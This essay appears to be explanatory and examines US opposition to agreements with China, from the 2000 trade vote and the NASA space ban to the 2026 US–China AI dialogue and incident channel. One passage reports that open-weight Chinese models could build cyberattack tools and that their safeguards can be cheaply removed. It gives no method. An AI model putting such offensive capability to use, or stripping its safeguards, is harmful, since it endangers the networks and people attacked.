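# Principled objections to major agreements with China in the US and allied countries, and their effect on AI diplomacy

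## What objecting in principle means, and what kinds of agreement are at stake

Since 2000 the United States and the European Union have negotiated large agreements with the People's Republic of China on trade, investment, science and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, some opponents rejected the idea of a deal with Beijing. They have included members of Congress from both parties, human rights groups and defence analysts. Their reasons, which had little to do with the text of the agreements, were that the Chinese government jails dissidents, breaks its promises, or means to displace the United States as the leading power. Some of the agreements failed or were narrowed, and others went through. It is often hard to say how much the objectors affected these outcomes, because Beijing, the White House and industry were also exerting pressure.

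Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Whether they can reach a firmer agreement depends partly on people in Washington and allied capitals who want no agreement with China at all.

### Two kinds of objection

An objection in principle to an agreement is based on who the other party is, so better terms would not remove it. A conditional objection would end if the other side met stated conditions. A typical condition is verification, a reliable way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

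An objection is conditional if different terms would change the objector's mind. Someone who would accept an agreement that put inspectors in the data centres and allowed withdrawal after the first violation is objecting conditionally, however angry they sound. The objection is in principle if no text would change the objector's mind, or if they would accept an agreement only with a different government in Beijing.

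The words people use are a poor guide, because the same sentence, such as "they will cheat", can express either kind of objection. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". American law would hold American firms to the rules, they reason, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed them. In their view a better text would not solve this, because the cheating stems from the kind of state China is, one in which politics overrides any rule, and from goals that conflict with American ones. They conclude that the United States should unilaterally deny China the technology and press its allies to do the same, and they name no terms they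 would accept.

A Cold War arms negotiator who said "they will cheat" could mean that the treaty needed inspectors. The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 to scrap intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors into the other's bases. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes hawkish American analysts, worried about AI safety, who argue that the United States reached arms control agreements with the Soviet Union without becoming its friend and can do the same with China. For someone who thinks this way, distrust is a reason to draft an agreement carefully. Similarly, a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues that AI talks could succeed without trust in Beijing if each side could see enough of what the other fears, and of what the other is doing about it, to keep suspicion in check.

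Actual objectors don't fit these definitions neatly. Part of Dodge and Hochberg's case is about AI and would apply to any rival. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. (According to their note, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument.) Someone who opposed an agreement for that reason alone would have a conditional objection, because a working inspection method would answer it, even if no such method is in sight. Dodge and Hochberg object in principle because their argument about the Chinese state would still apply if such a method were invented.

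Some opposition has nothing to do with China. Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An official who dislikes AI rules in general would reject the same agreement if Britain proposed it. A second useful question is therefore whether the person would sign the agreement with some other country.

An objector may also oppose one form of agreement while supporting another. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support US–China talks on AI so long as they remain a modest exchange of technical practice. They do not want the talks to become a negotiation in the style of arms control, and they would exclude export controls from discussion. These are the rules that forbid the sale abroad of goods such as advanced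 chips or require a license for it.

### From a dialogue to a treaty

An AI agreement can take five forms, which differ in how tightly they bind the parties and in how many veto points they have, meaning stages at which a person or body can block or delay the agreement. The veto points described here are American. In China, the Communist Party leadership makes the decision for all five forms.

The weakest form of agreement is a dialogue, in which officials meet and exchange views. The president or a cabinet department can open one without anyone's approval. Either government can end it by staying away, and Congress can cut off its funding with a rider, a condition attached to a spending law that lasts only as long as Congress renews it. The two governments set up a dialogue in September 2026. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results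 from Xi's visit to Washington published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and gives its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every sort, so the White House's name does not signal a more ambitious agenda.

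An incident channel goes one step further by giving each government a standing line on which to warn the other of a serious AI incident. The September 2026 list includes one. Such a channel also needs only the consent of the two executives, and Congress has the same power over its funding. Its particular weakness is that either side can leave a message unanswered.

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. In 2024, after a year of hard diplomacy, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had made a broader promise that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report published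 by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Every recent administration has held that the president can make such promises alone. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, describes a long dispute over how far this power goes. Congress has considered bills to bar major military commitments made without its approval, but has never enacted one. In the annual defence law for 2023, it did require the administration to report non-binding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy. The requirement does not cover agreements that rest on the legal powers of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so a promise about military AI might not have to be reported. Because a political commitment needs no vote in Congress, objectors have few ways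 to stop it, and the next president can easily drop it.

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements take this form. Who must approve one depends on the source of the president's authority. If the authority comes from an act of Congress, both houses must pass that act, before or after the negotiation. If it comes from an earlier treaty, the Senate has already consented to that treaty. A president who relies on constitutional powers alone needs no approval, but if those powers are unclear and Congress objects, it is uncertain whether the courts would give the agreement effect. Congress can also obstruct any agreement that requires a change in American law, because only Congress can make that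 change.

In US law, a treaty is an agreement that the president can ratify only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so just over a third of them can block it. The Senate can also consent with conditions, and the president must then accept them or abandon ratification. If the conditions alter the text, the other country must also agree. Presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements as treaties. A 1961 law generally forbids presidents to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a cap on AI development would count as a limit on armaments is unsettled.

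By early December 2026, everything the two governments had announced on AI took one of the three non-binding forms. Some in Congress want more than that. In September 2026, Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. The committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* uses the term "formal agreement", which could mean either an executive agreement or a treaty.

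### Frontier models, chips and fears

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments care about these systems because new and dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers did not know about, in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker who had such a model before the makers fixed the flaws could break into many computers.

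Building a frontier AI model and running it for millions of users both take enormous amounts of computation, which is done on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the factories and machines that produce them are mostly in countries allied or friendly to the United States. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress in June 2026 that China therefore has less and lower-quality computing power than the United States and its allies. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that the shortage of advanced chips is the main thing holding them back.

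American export controls aim to preserve that gap. In November 2026 the best AI chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, by then the company's second-tier product. Bessent said that few orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own supply. That same month the Commerce Department moved against a workaround in which Chinese firms rent computing power from data centres abroad. Some restricted chips still get past the controls. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the controls to be much stricter, mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite estimates that the allied advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

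Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in a bargain over AI, so people who distrust any such bargain work hard to keep chips out of it.

The fears about AI that American officials voice are mostly about China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were stealing advanced AI from US firms on an "industrial" scale. Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), an account of the September summit, reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and that Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop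 under human control.

The Chinese worry most relevant to an agreement closely resembles the American one. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford University, describes concern in Beijing that American firms will build powerful hacking tools and refuse China access to them, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. The contributor thinks this gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an essay published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that as AI systems grow more autonomous, a government in a crisis may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. An incident channel is meant to address that problem, but it does nothing about theft or the race for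 chips.

### Timeline

- **May 2000:** The US House of Representatives votes for permanent normal trade relations with China. The Senate follows in September.
- **April 2011:** Congress passes a rider that restricts cooperation between NASA, the US space agency, and China.
- **December 2020:** The European Union and China conclude negotiations on an investment agreement in principle.
- **May 2021:** The European Parliament freezes its consideration of the investment agreement.
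- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and China attends.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **December 2024:** The United States and China renew their science agreement in a narrower form that leaves out AI.
- **May 2026:** Trump meets Xi in Beijing, on what CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* identifies as the first visit to China by a US president since 2017.
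- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi pays a state visit to the United States, and the two governments announce the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, with disputes over AI chips still open, as reported by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- **Mid-December 2026:** Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in the year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

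## The 2000 trade vote and the groups that oppose major deals with China today

In 2000, most American groups that distrusted deals with Beijing campaigned together against a trade bill but failed to stop it. Many of their successors cite that defeat as the reason not to sign anything similar.

### What Congress voted on

Under the Trade Act of 1974, the president could give certain communist countries ordinary tariff rates only one year at a time. China had received them since 1980, and each renewal gave Congress a chance to object. Many members took that chance after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. *Ten Years in U.S.-China Policy*, a Congressional Research Service study (Dumbaugh, 2000), reports that both houses passed bills in 1991 and 1992 attaching new conditions to China's trade status. President George H.W. Bush vetoed both bills. The House voted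 to override the vetoes, but the Senate did not.

In November 1999 President Bill Clinton's negotiators agreed terms with China for its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which enforces international trade rules. The bill that followed would end the yearly review of China's trade status and grant "permanent normal trade relations". *Senate Passes China PNTR Bill in 83-15 Vote* (La Rocque, 2000) describes the bill's terms. The president could grant the permanent status once China had joined the WTO, provided he certified that the terms of entry were at least as good as those agreed in 1999. He could also raise duties if a surge of Chinese goods disrupted an American market. A new 23-member commission, drawn mostly from Congress, would monitor human rights in China.

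Members of Congress were deciding whether to give up their annual vote on China's trade status so that American exporters would get the full benefit of the Chinese tariff cuts. China's entry into the WTO did not depend on the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs China Trade Bill* reported that China expected to join soon whatever Congress did, and that it had reached its own accord with the European Union the week before.

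The House passed the bill on 24 May 2000 by 237 votes to 197. Republicans voted 164 to 57 in favour, Democrats voted 138 to 73 against, and both independents voted no. The Senate passed it on 19 September by 83 to 15. The USC US-China Institute's *Senate Permanent Normal Trade Relations Vote, 2000* lists seven Democrats and eight Republicans as voting against. Clinton had not submitted the trade deal as a treaty, so simple majorities were enough. The bill would have easily met a two-thirds threshold in the Senate but fallen more than 50 votes short of one in the House.

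### The coalition against the bill

Charlie Norwood, a Republican congressman from Georgia, said the vote came down to "jobs, bombs and Bibles".

The trade unions opposed the bill over jobs. Their federation, the AFL-CIO, led the lobbying, and labour's television advertisements showed a Chinese sweatshop. Opponents of the bill predicted that it would eliminate as many as 872,000 American jobs over a decade. David Bonior, the second-ranking Democrat in the House, made the human rights case in labour's terms. In a speech that the State Department's Washington File published as *Democrats in House Argue Against China PNTR*, he asked colleagues whether they stood with the dissident Wei Jingsheng or with the multinational corporations.

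Wei, who had spent most of the previous two decades as a political prisoner, campaigned against the bill and warned that it would embolden Beijing against Taiwan. Other opponents wanted a Taiwan security amendment. Senator Fred Thompson of Tennessee tried to attach a bill aimed at China's role in spreading dangerous weapons, but the Senate passed the trade bill without it.

Religious opposition to the bill was broad. Baptist Press reported that the Southern Baptist Convention's public-policy agency appeared at a news conference with the Family Research Council, Focus on the Family and Concerned Women for America. Catholic and Methodist bodies also opposed the bill, according to the AFL-CIO's *Religious Leaders Oppose Permanent Normal Trade Relations for China*. The unions welcomed this support, and their campaign pages quoted Focus on the Family, a conservative group that otherwise had little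 in common with organised labour.

Much of this opposition was conditional, at least as stated. Norwood had voted for one-year renewals before, and said Congress could "visit this down the road". Senator Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted to keep the annual review because it was "about the only leverage we have left" on human rights. Tom Minnery of Focus on the Family came closer to objecting on principle when he called the bill appeasement of "the worst kind of bully".

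Richard Land, who ran the Southern Baptist agency, is harder to classify as a principled or conditional objector. He said Congress should consider permanent trade status once China "finally demonstrates a change in both human rights policy and practice". A Chinese government could in theory meet that condition, but it concerns how China treats its own believers, which a tariff schedule does not address. Negotiators of a narrow agreement on tariffs or AI can do almost nothing to satisfy an objector like Land, so in practice they face the same opposition as if he objected in principle.

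### Why the objectors lost

The objectors lost the vote even though they were ahead in two polls. A Pew poll released in May 2000 found 49 per cent of Americans opposed to normal trade ties with China and 30 per cent in favour. Public Citizen, a consumer group in the coalition, cited a Harris poll from the month before in which 79 per cent opposed the policy. The 30-point difference in opposition between polls taken so close together suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

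Business had far more at stake in this vote than in most. Companies that had stayed out of earlier trade fights sent their chief executives to lobby Congress in person. Samuel Maury of the Business Roundtable, which led the corporate effort, called it "a bring-home-the-bacon deal". The White House offered wavering members help with pet projects, and some Texas Democrats who backed the bill got a faster federal review of a gas pipeline. Republican leaders persuaded three-quarters of their members to vote for the bill, though it was a Democratic president's top priority.

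The coalition also failed to win over everyone who shared its view of China. Dumbaugh notes that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, championed the bill even though it regarded China as a potential security threat. Some evangelical leaders also favoured the bill.

The annual review had also lost force because for years members could vote to punish China, sure that the president would veto the bill. In 1993 Clinton tied renewal of China's trade status to progress on human rights, which meant a president might sign such a bill. Dumbaugh observes that Congress then pressed less vigorously to revoke the status. Some members had evidently supported the earlier bills only because they expected a veto, so congressional statements against Beijing may not predict how members would vote on a deal.

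The objectors did narrow the deal slightly. Supporters added the human rights commission and the protection against import surges to win a majority. Beijing called the commission "unacceptable" but kept to the agreement. Congress could still monitor China, but it no longer had a yearly chance to act on what it found.

### How the vote became the objectors' main exhibit

In the White House's *Clinton Statement on House PNTR Vote* (2000), released the day of the vote, Clinton called it a step toward "reform in China". Thompson was less sure. He said Washington was betting that commerce would lead to a more open and democratic society, while China's leaders were betting that they could open the economy and keep "dictatorial control from the top". China's leaders won their bet. Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong that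 ended most organised opposition there.

So the objectors forecast Chinese politics better than Clinton did, but it is unclear whether their remedy, annual review, would have worked. In 20 years of reviews Congress never took away China's trade privilege, and Wellstone himself granted that annual review had "not been used as effectively as it should be".

Their forecast about jobs is harder to judge. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the figures that politicians quote most. It estimates how much Chinese competition contributed to the fall in American manufacturing employment, from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011. It compares detailed manufacturing industries to see whether those facing the fastest growth in Chinese imports lost the most jobs. Imports might also rise because an American industry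 was already failing, so this line of research measures China's competitive strength by its exports to other rich countries, which American troubles did not cause.

Competition from Chinese imports directly eliminated an estimated 560,000 manufacturing jobs, about a tenth of the decline in manufacturing employment. Including the effect on suppliers, which lose orders when a factory closes, raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. A separate comparison of local labour markets with more and less exposure to Chinese goods put the loss at 2.4 million jobs. Autor has since called the two million figure "something of an upper bound", in an interview quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

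These estimates measure the effects of Chinese competition, and only part of that competition came from the vote. Acemoglu and his co-authors say they were measuring China's growth in productivity. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, isolate the effect of the law. Before 2000, every importer faced the risk that Congress would refuse renewal and that tariffs would jump to rates dating from 1930. The jump would have been far larger for some products than for others. The law removed that risk, so its effect should have been largest where the jump would have been largest. Pierce and Schott found that the more exposed industries did lose more jobs and import more from China.

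Another piece from the Cato Institute accepts that the law probably sped up the growth of Chinese exports by removing this uncertainty, but argues that China's own market reforms were the main cause of the growth. The two positions can both be right. If they are, the vote led to the loss of some factory jobs, but a politician who blames it for two million lost jobs is including losses that a "no" vote would not have prevented.

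Economists also dispute whether the country lost jobs overall. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used confidential Census records that follow individual workplaces and found that gains in service jobs offset the factory losses on average. About 40 per cent of the manufacturing loss came from plants that stayed open and switched to work such as research or wholesale. The paper attributes its disagreement with earlier studies to differences in how they classify industries, how they scale the imports and which year they start from, and says that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. CSIS's *The China Shock* summarises the work of a third team, which counted the benefit to American firms that buy cheaper Chinese parts and found a net gain in jobs in the average region.

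Researchers disagree less about where the losses fell. Even Bloom and colleagues found that service jobs barely made up for lost factory jobs in places with few graduates and many factories, which include much of the Midwest and the South. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus People* that employment in the exposed areas recovered after 2010, but almost entirely because young adults and immigrants took their first American jobs there. The workers who were there when the imports arrived never fully recovered their earnings, so voters in those towns have little reason to care about the national average.

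CSIS complains that Washington has adopted one side of an unresolved academic debate and used it to justify tariffs. That criticism seems fair, but the political lesson doesn't depend on the exact number of jobs lost. Presidents and executives promised that a deal with Beijing would help American workers and loosen the Communist Party's control, but many of those workers ended up worse off and the Party kept its control.

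The lesson applies to some AI agreements more than others. A hotline for reporting AI accidents would not open a market, and its supporters would not have to promise that it will change China. A bargain that traded advanced chips for safety promises would be much closer to what Congress approved in 2000. An American industry would profit immediately, the United States could not take back the chips it had sold, and what it got in return would depend on how Beijing behaved later.

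### The old coalition in 2026

The unions had used much the same arguments in 1993 against the North American trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, so their objection in 2000 was not mainly to China. The AFL-CIO's work on AI has concentrated on how employers use it, and in 2023 the federation announced a partnership with Microsoft on AI and the workplace. An AI safety agreement with China would not move factory jobs abroad, so the unions, which did most of the organising in 2000, have no obvious reason to oppose one.

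Human rights advocates lost the vote, but the bill created a commission that Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican who had spoken against the bill at the Baptist Press event, later chaired. The advocates' main complaint about Chinese AI is its use in surveillance. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and showed how it flagged ordinary behaviour for investigation. Advocates with this concern would have good reason to oppose sharing technology that the police could use, but much less reason to oppose a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, unless they believe, as Land did, that there should be no normal dealings with Beijing until it treats its people better.

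Religious conservatives still condemn Beijing. In 2021 the Southern Baptists passed a resolution on the persecution of the Uyghurs. Their 2023 resolution on AI was about human dignity. But religious conservatives were already fading as a lobby on China at the time of the 2000 trade vote. Dumbaugh wrote in December 2000 that the Family Research Council and the Christian Coalition had kept a noticeably lower profile since peaking in 1997 and 1998.

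Supporters of Taiwan worry that a president negotiating an AI agreement with China might also make concessions about the island, and this makes them wary of summits in general. The wording of an AI agreement can't fully remove that worry. Their objection is conditional, because they would have less to fear from an AI agreement negotiated on its own than from one reached as part of a package.

The defence hawks have changed most since 2000, when they were the junior partners and were split over trade. On AI they are now the most prominent voices. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China "or any other adversary"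 gain an edge. Neither remark was about an agreement, but anyone who thinks the nation that leads in AI will set the terms of the world economy has a reason to refuse mutual limits, however well inspectors could check them. That reason would apply to any serious rival, and distrust of the Communist Party adds to it.

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas extended the suspicion to domestic politics the same month, when he asked the Justice Department to investigate what he called a China-linked influence campaign against American data centres, according to *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026). People who see Beijing's influence in opposition to building AI at home could also see it in a proposal to restrain AI jointly with China.

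Some Democrats oppose selling advanced chips to China but want talks with it on AI. These positions are consistent, because they object to helping a rival build stronger systems and think existing systems already endanger both countries. In September 2026, some Senate Democrats asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on frontier models, which shows how far this side of the party is willing to go. Its members would probably oppose an agreement that required the US to sell China chips, so their objections depend on the terms, and a negotiator could win them over.

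Business support may be the largest difference from 2000. Chief executives lobbied for the trade bill because it opened a market to them, which an AI safety agreement would not do. Chip companies have a commercial reason to argue for exports, but that would help an agreement only if it included chip exports, and such an agreement would lose Democratic support.

### The House Select Committee on China

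The objectors in 2000 had no congressional committee of their own, and the committees in charge of trade mostly wanted to keep trade separate from other disputes with China. Since 2023 the House has had a committee focused solely on the Chinese Communist Party. It can hold hearings, demand documents and publish findings, but it cannot block an agreement by itself.

The committee published two reports in November 2026. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* alleged that China acquires advanced chip technology through legal purchases, smuggling and industrial-scale fraud, according to ChinaTechNews in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The second report, written jointly with the House Homeland Security Committee and published on 20 November, concerned Chinese open-weight models, whose makers publish the models' internal numbers so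 that anyone can download, run and alter them.

The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, had opened the inquiry in April. They took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their foreword, they compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio because people can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

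The report found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, that nobody can easily track this use, and that the United States has no open-weight rival at the same price and performance. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on copying. Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk, then trained their own models on them. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations in the report, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The recommendations are grouped under five headings, one of which covers work with allies and none of which mentions negotiation with Beijing.

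Moolenaar uses the language of someone who objects in principle. When he announced the inquiry, he referred to "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

He and Garbarino also write that a company adopting a model brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing. No test result would remove that worry entirely. Yet in their July letter to DoorDash, included in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they conceded that American companies may choose Chinese models because the models are capable, cheaper and easier to customise.

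Some of these groups' strongest evidence can also support a deal with China. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back as too dangerous only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The groups also cite an attacker who used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese hacking tool to breach several large South Korean banks in the autumn.

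Barring Chinese models from federal contracts would not stop criminals from downloading them. China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model, which is a reason to talk to Beijing. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They treat this as a danger to customers who depend on them, but someone worried mainly about hackers would welcome the restriction.

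### Warnings against broad measures

Asian-American groups object instead to the harm that campaigns against Beijing do to people of Chinese descent. At a Select Committee hearing on economic espionage in June 2026, John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice told members to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Yang and others at the hearing accepted that Beijing steals secrets but argued that measures aimed broadly at students, researchers, property owners and private Chinese companies make the United States less secure.

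There is precedent for their concern. Six days before the Senate passed the trade bill in 2000, a federal judge apologised to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American nuclear scientist who had spent nine months in solitary confinement during an espionage investigation. Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for mishandling data. In 2022 the Justice Department closed its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after civil rights groups complained that it cast suspicion on researchers because of their ancestry. Yang's warning is about domestic measures and is not an endorsement of an AI agreement, but it is relevant to one because technical talks need specialists who can deal with Chinese colleagues without becoming suspects.

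### What the public thinks

Most Americans share the objectors' unfavourable view of China, but many still want to deal with it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 77 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of China, down from 81 per cent a year before. Given a choice of partner, competitor or enemy, 33 per cent called China an enemy, down from 42 per cent. That July the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about 2,100 adults to choose between "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and working to limit its power. Cooperation was the choice of 53 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

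None of these questions mentioned AI, and an unfavourable opinion of China is a poor measure of opposition to an agreement with it. In 2000, pollsters asked about the trade deal itself, and Congress passed it even though the public opposed it.

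## The ban on space cooperation and the science agreement that leaves out AI

Frank Wolf, a Republican who represented northern Virginia in the House from 1981 to 2015, voted against permanent trade relations with China in 2000. In 2011 he avoided the need to win such a vote by putting a few lines into a spending law, and they have kept NASA from almost all direct work with China ever since. The science agreement between the two countries was harder to attack because it was already in force and had defenders. Its opponents failed to end it, but the version the two governments signed in 2024 leaves out AI.

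### Frank Wolf's rider

Wolf had campaigned for two decades against Beijing's treatment of prisoners and religious believers. He visited a Beijing prison in 1991 and Tibet in 1997, and he sponsored the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998 in the House. In 2008 he said hackers in China had broken into his office computers, which held files on dissidents. When the journal Science asked him about the space ban in 2011, he said the United States had nothing to gain from dealing with China, called the matter a moral one, and asked whether anyone would have run a joint programme with Stalin. He also feared that China would take American technology. Safeguards might have eased that fear, but they would not have removed his moral objection, so he opposed cooperation in principle.

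By 2011 Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that writes the budgets of NASA and of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. His rider went into the law that funded the government for the rest of that year. The rider, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), barred both bodies from using their money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any policy, programme or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also could not pay to host official Chinese visitors. Exceptions required a later law that specifically authorised the activity.

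President Barack Obama signed the spending law on 15 April 2011, a week after a budget dispute had nearly shut the government down. He could hardly have vetoed it over a few lines about China, and members of Congress never had to vote on space cooperation by itself.

Within a month, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), led by Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, met Chinese officials despite the rider. Armstrong (2011), *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that between 6 and 10 May OSTP led talks on innovation policy, joined a wider dialogue run by the State and Treasury departments, and gave a dinner for the visitors. One aim was to persuade Beijing to drop procurement and patent rules that hurt American companies. These events cost OSTP about $3,500, including staff time. Wolf asked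 the GAO to investigate, and it found that OSTP had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. The GAO left it to the courts to decide whether the rider was constitutional.

The Justice Department had already told OSTP to go ahead. In its view, the president alone chooses who speaks for the United States abroad, and Congress cannot use a spending condition to stop that person from doing so. OSTP could therefore spend money on the meetings and on the preparation, travel, translation and small gifts they involved. But the department considered part of the rider valid, because Congress may refuse to pay for carrying out an agreement once diplomats have made it. If OSTP and China agreed on energy-efficiency benchmarks, for example, Congress could decline to fund a conference at which American businesses worked out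 how to meet them.

Holdren told Congress that the department's opinion was "binding on me", according to The Washington Times (2011). No court settled the dispute. Congress cut OSTP's budget for 2012 by about a third, and many people in Washington thought the China meetings were one reason.

### The exception and the yearly renewal

The 2012 spending law added a second exception to the ban, which Congress has since tightened. NASA or OSTP may go ahead with an activity if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology, data or other information that bears on national or economic security. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The human rights condition keeps some of Wolf's moral objection in the law. The agency must send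 the certification to the House and Senate appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, along with the agenda, main participants and location.

In this procedure, the agency certifies, the FBI advises, and the committees get notice but no vote. The committees do write NASA's budget, however, so NASA has good reason not to send them a certification they would dislike. People often misdescribe the procedure. Wikipedia's *Wolf Amendment* says NASA receives a certification from the FBI, and *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, in the space-industry publication Payload, says agencies secure approval from Congress.

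Congress has renewed the rider every year under Obama, Trump and Biden, with both Democratic and Republican House majorities, and for more than a decade after Wolf retired. In the yearly review of China's trade status, objectors needed a majority to change anything, but with the rider, supporters of cooperation have to persuade appropriators to remove it from a must-pass bill, and few members would gain anything by trying.

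Support for the ban is also solid. Payload reports that the leaders of the space committees in both houses have backed it. The House Select Committee on China listed it among its successes in *House Passes Select Committee National Security Wins in Funding Legislation*. In July 2025 Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025), which would make the yearly rider permanent law. In early December 2026 the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on the 11th, and such laws normally carry over the previous year's riders.

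### What the rider stopped and what it allowed

The ban covers only bilateral work, but officials have sometimes applied it more widely. In 2013 staff at a NASA research centre in California turned away Chinese scientists who wanted to attend a conference on planets around other stars, partly because of the ban and partly because of a separate freeze on visits by citizens of several countries. Several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf then wrote to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that his ban did not cover multilateral meetings, and NASA let the Chinese scientists apply again.

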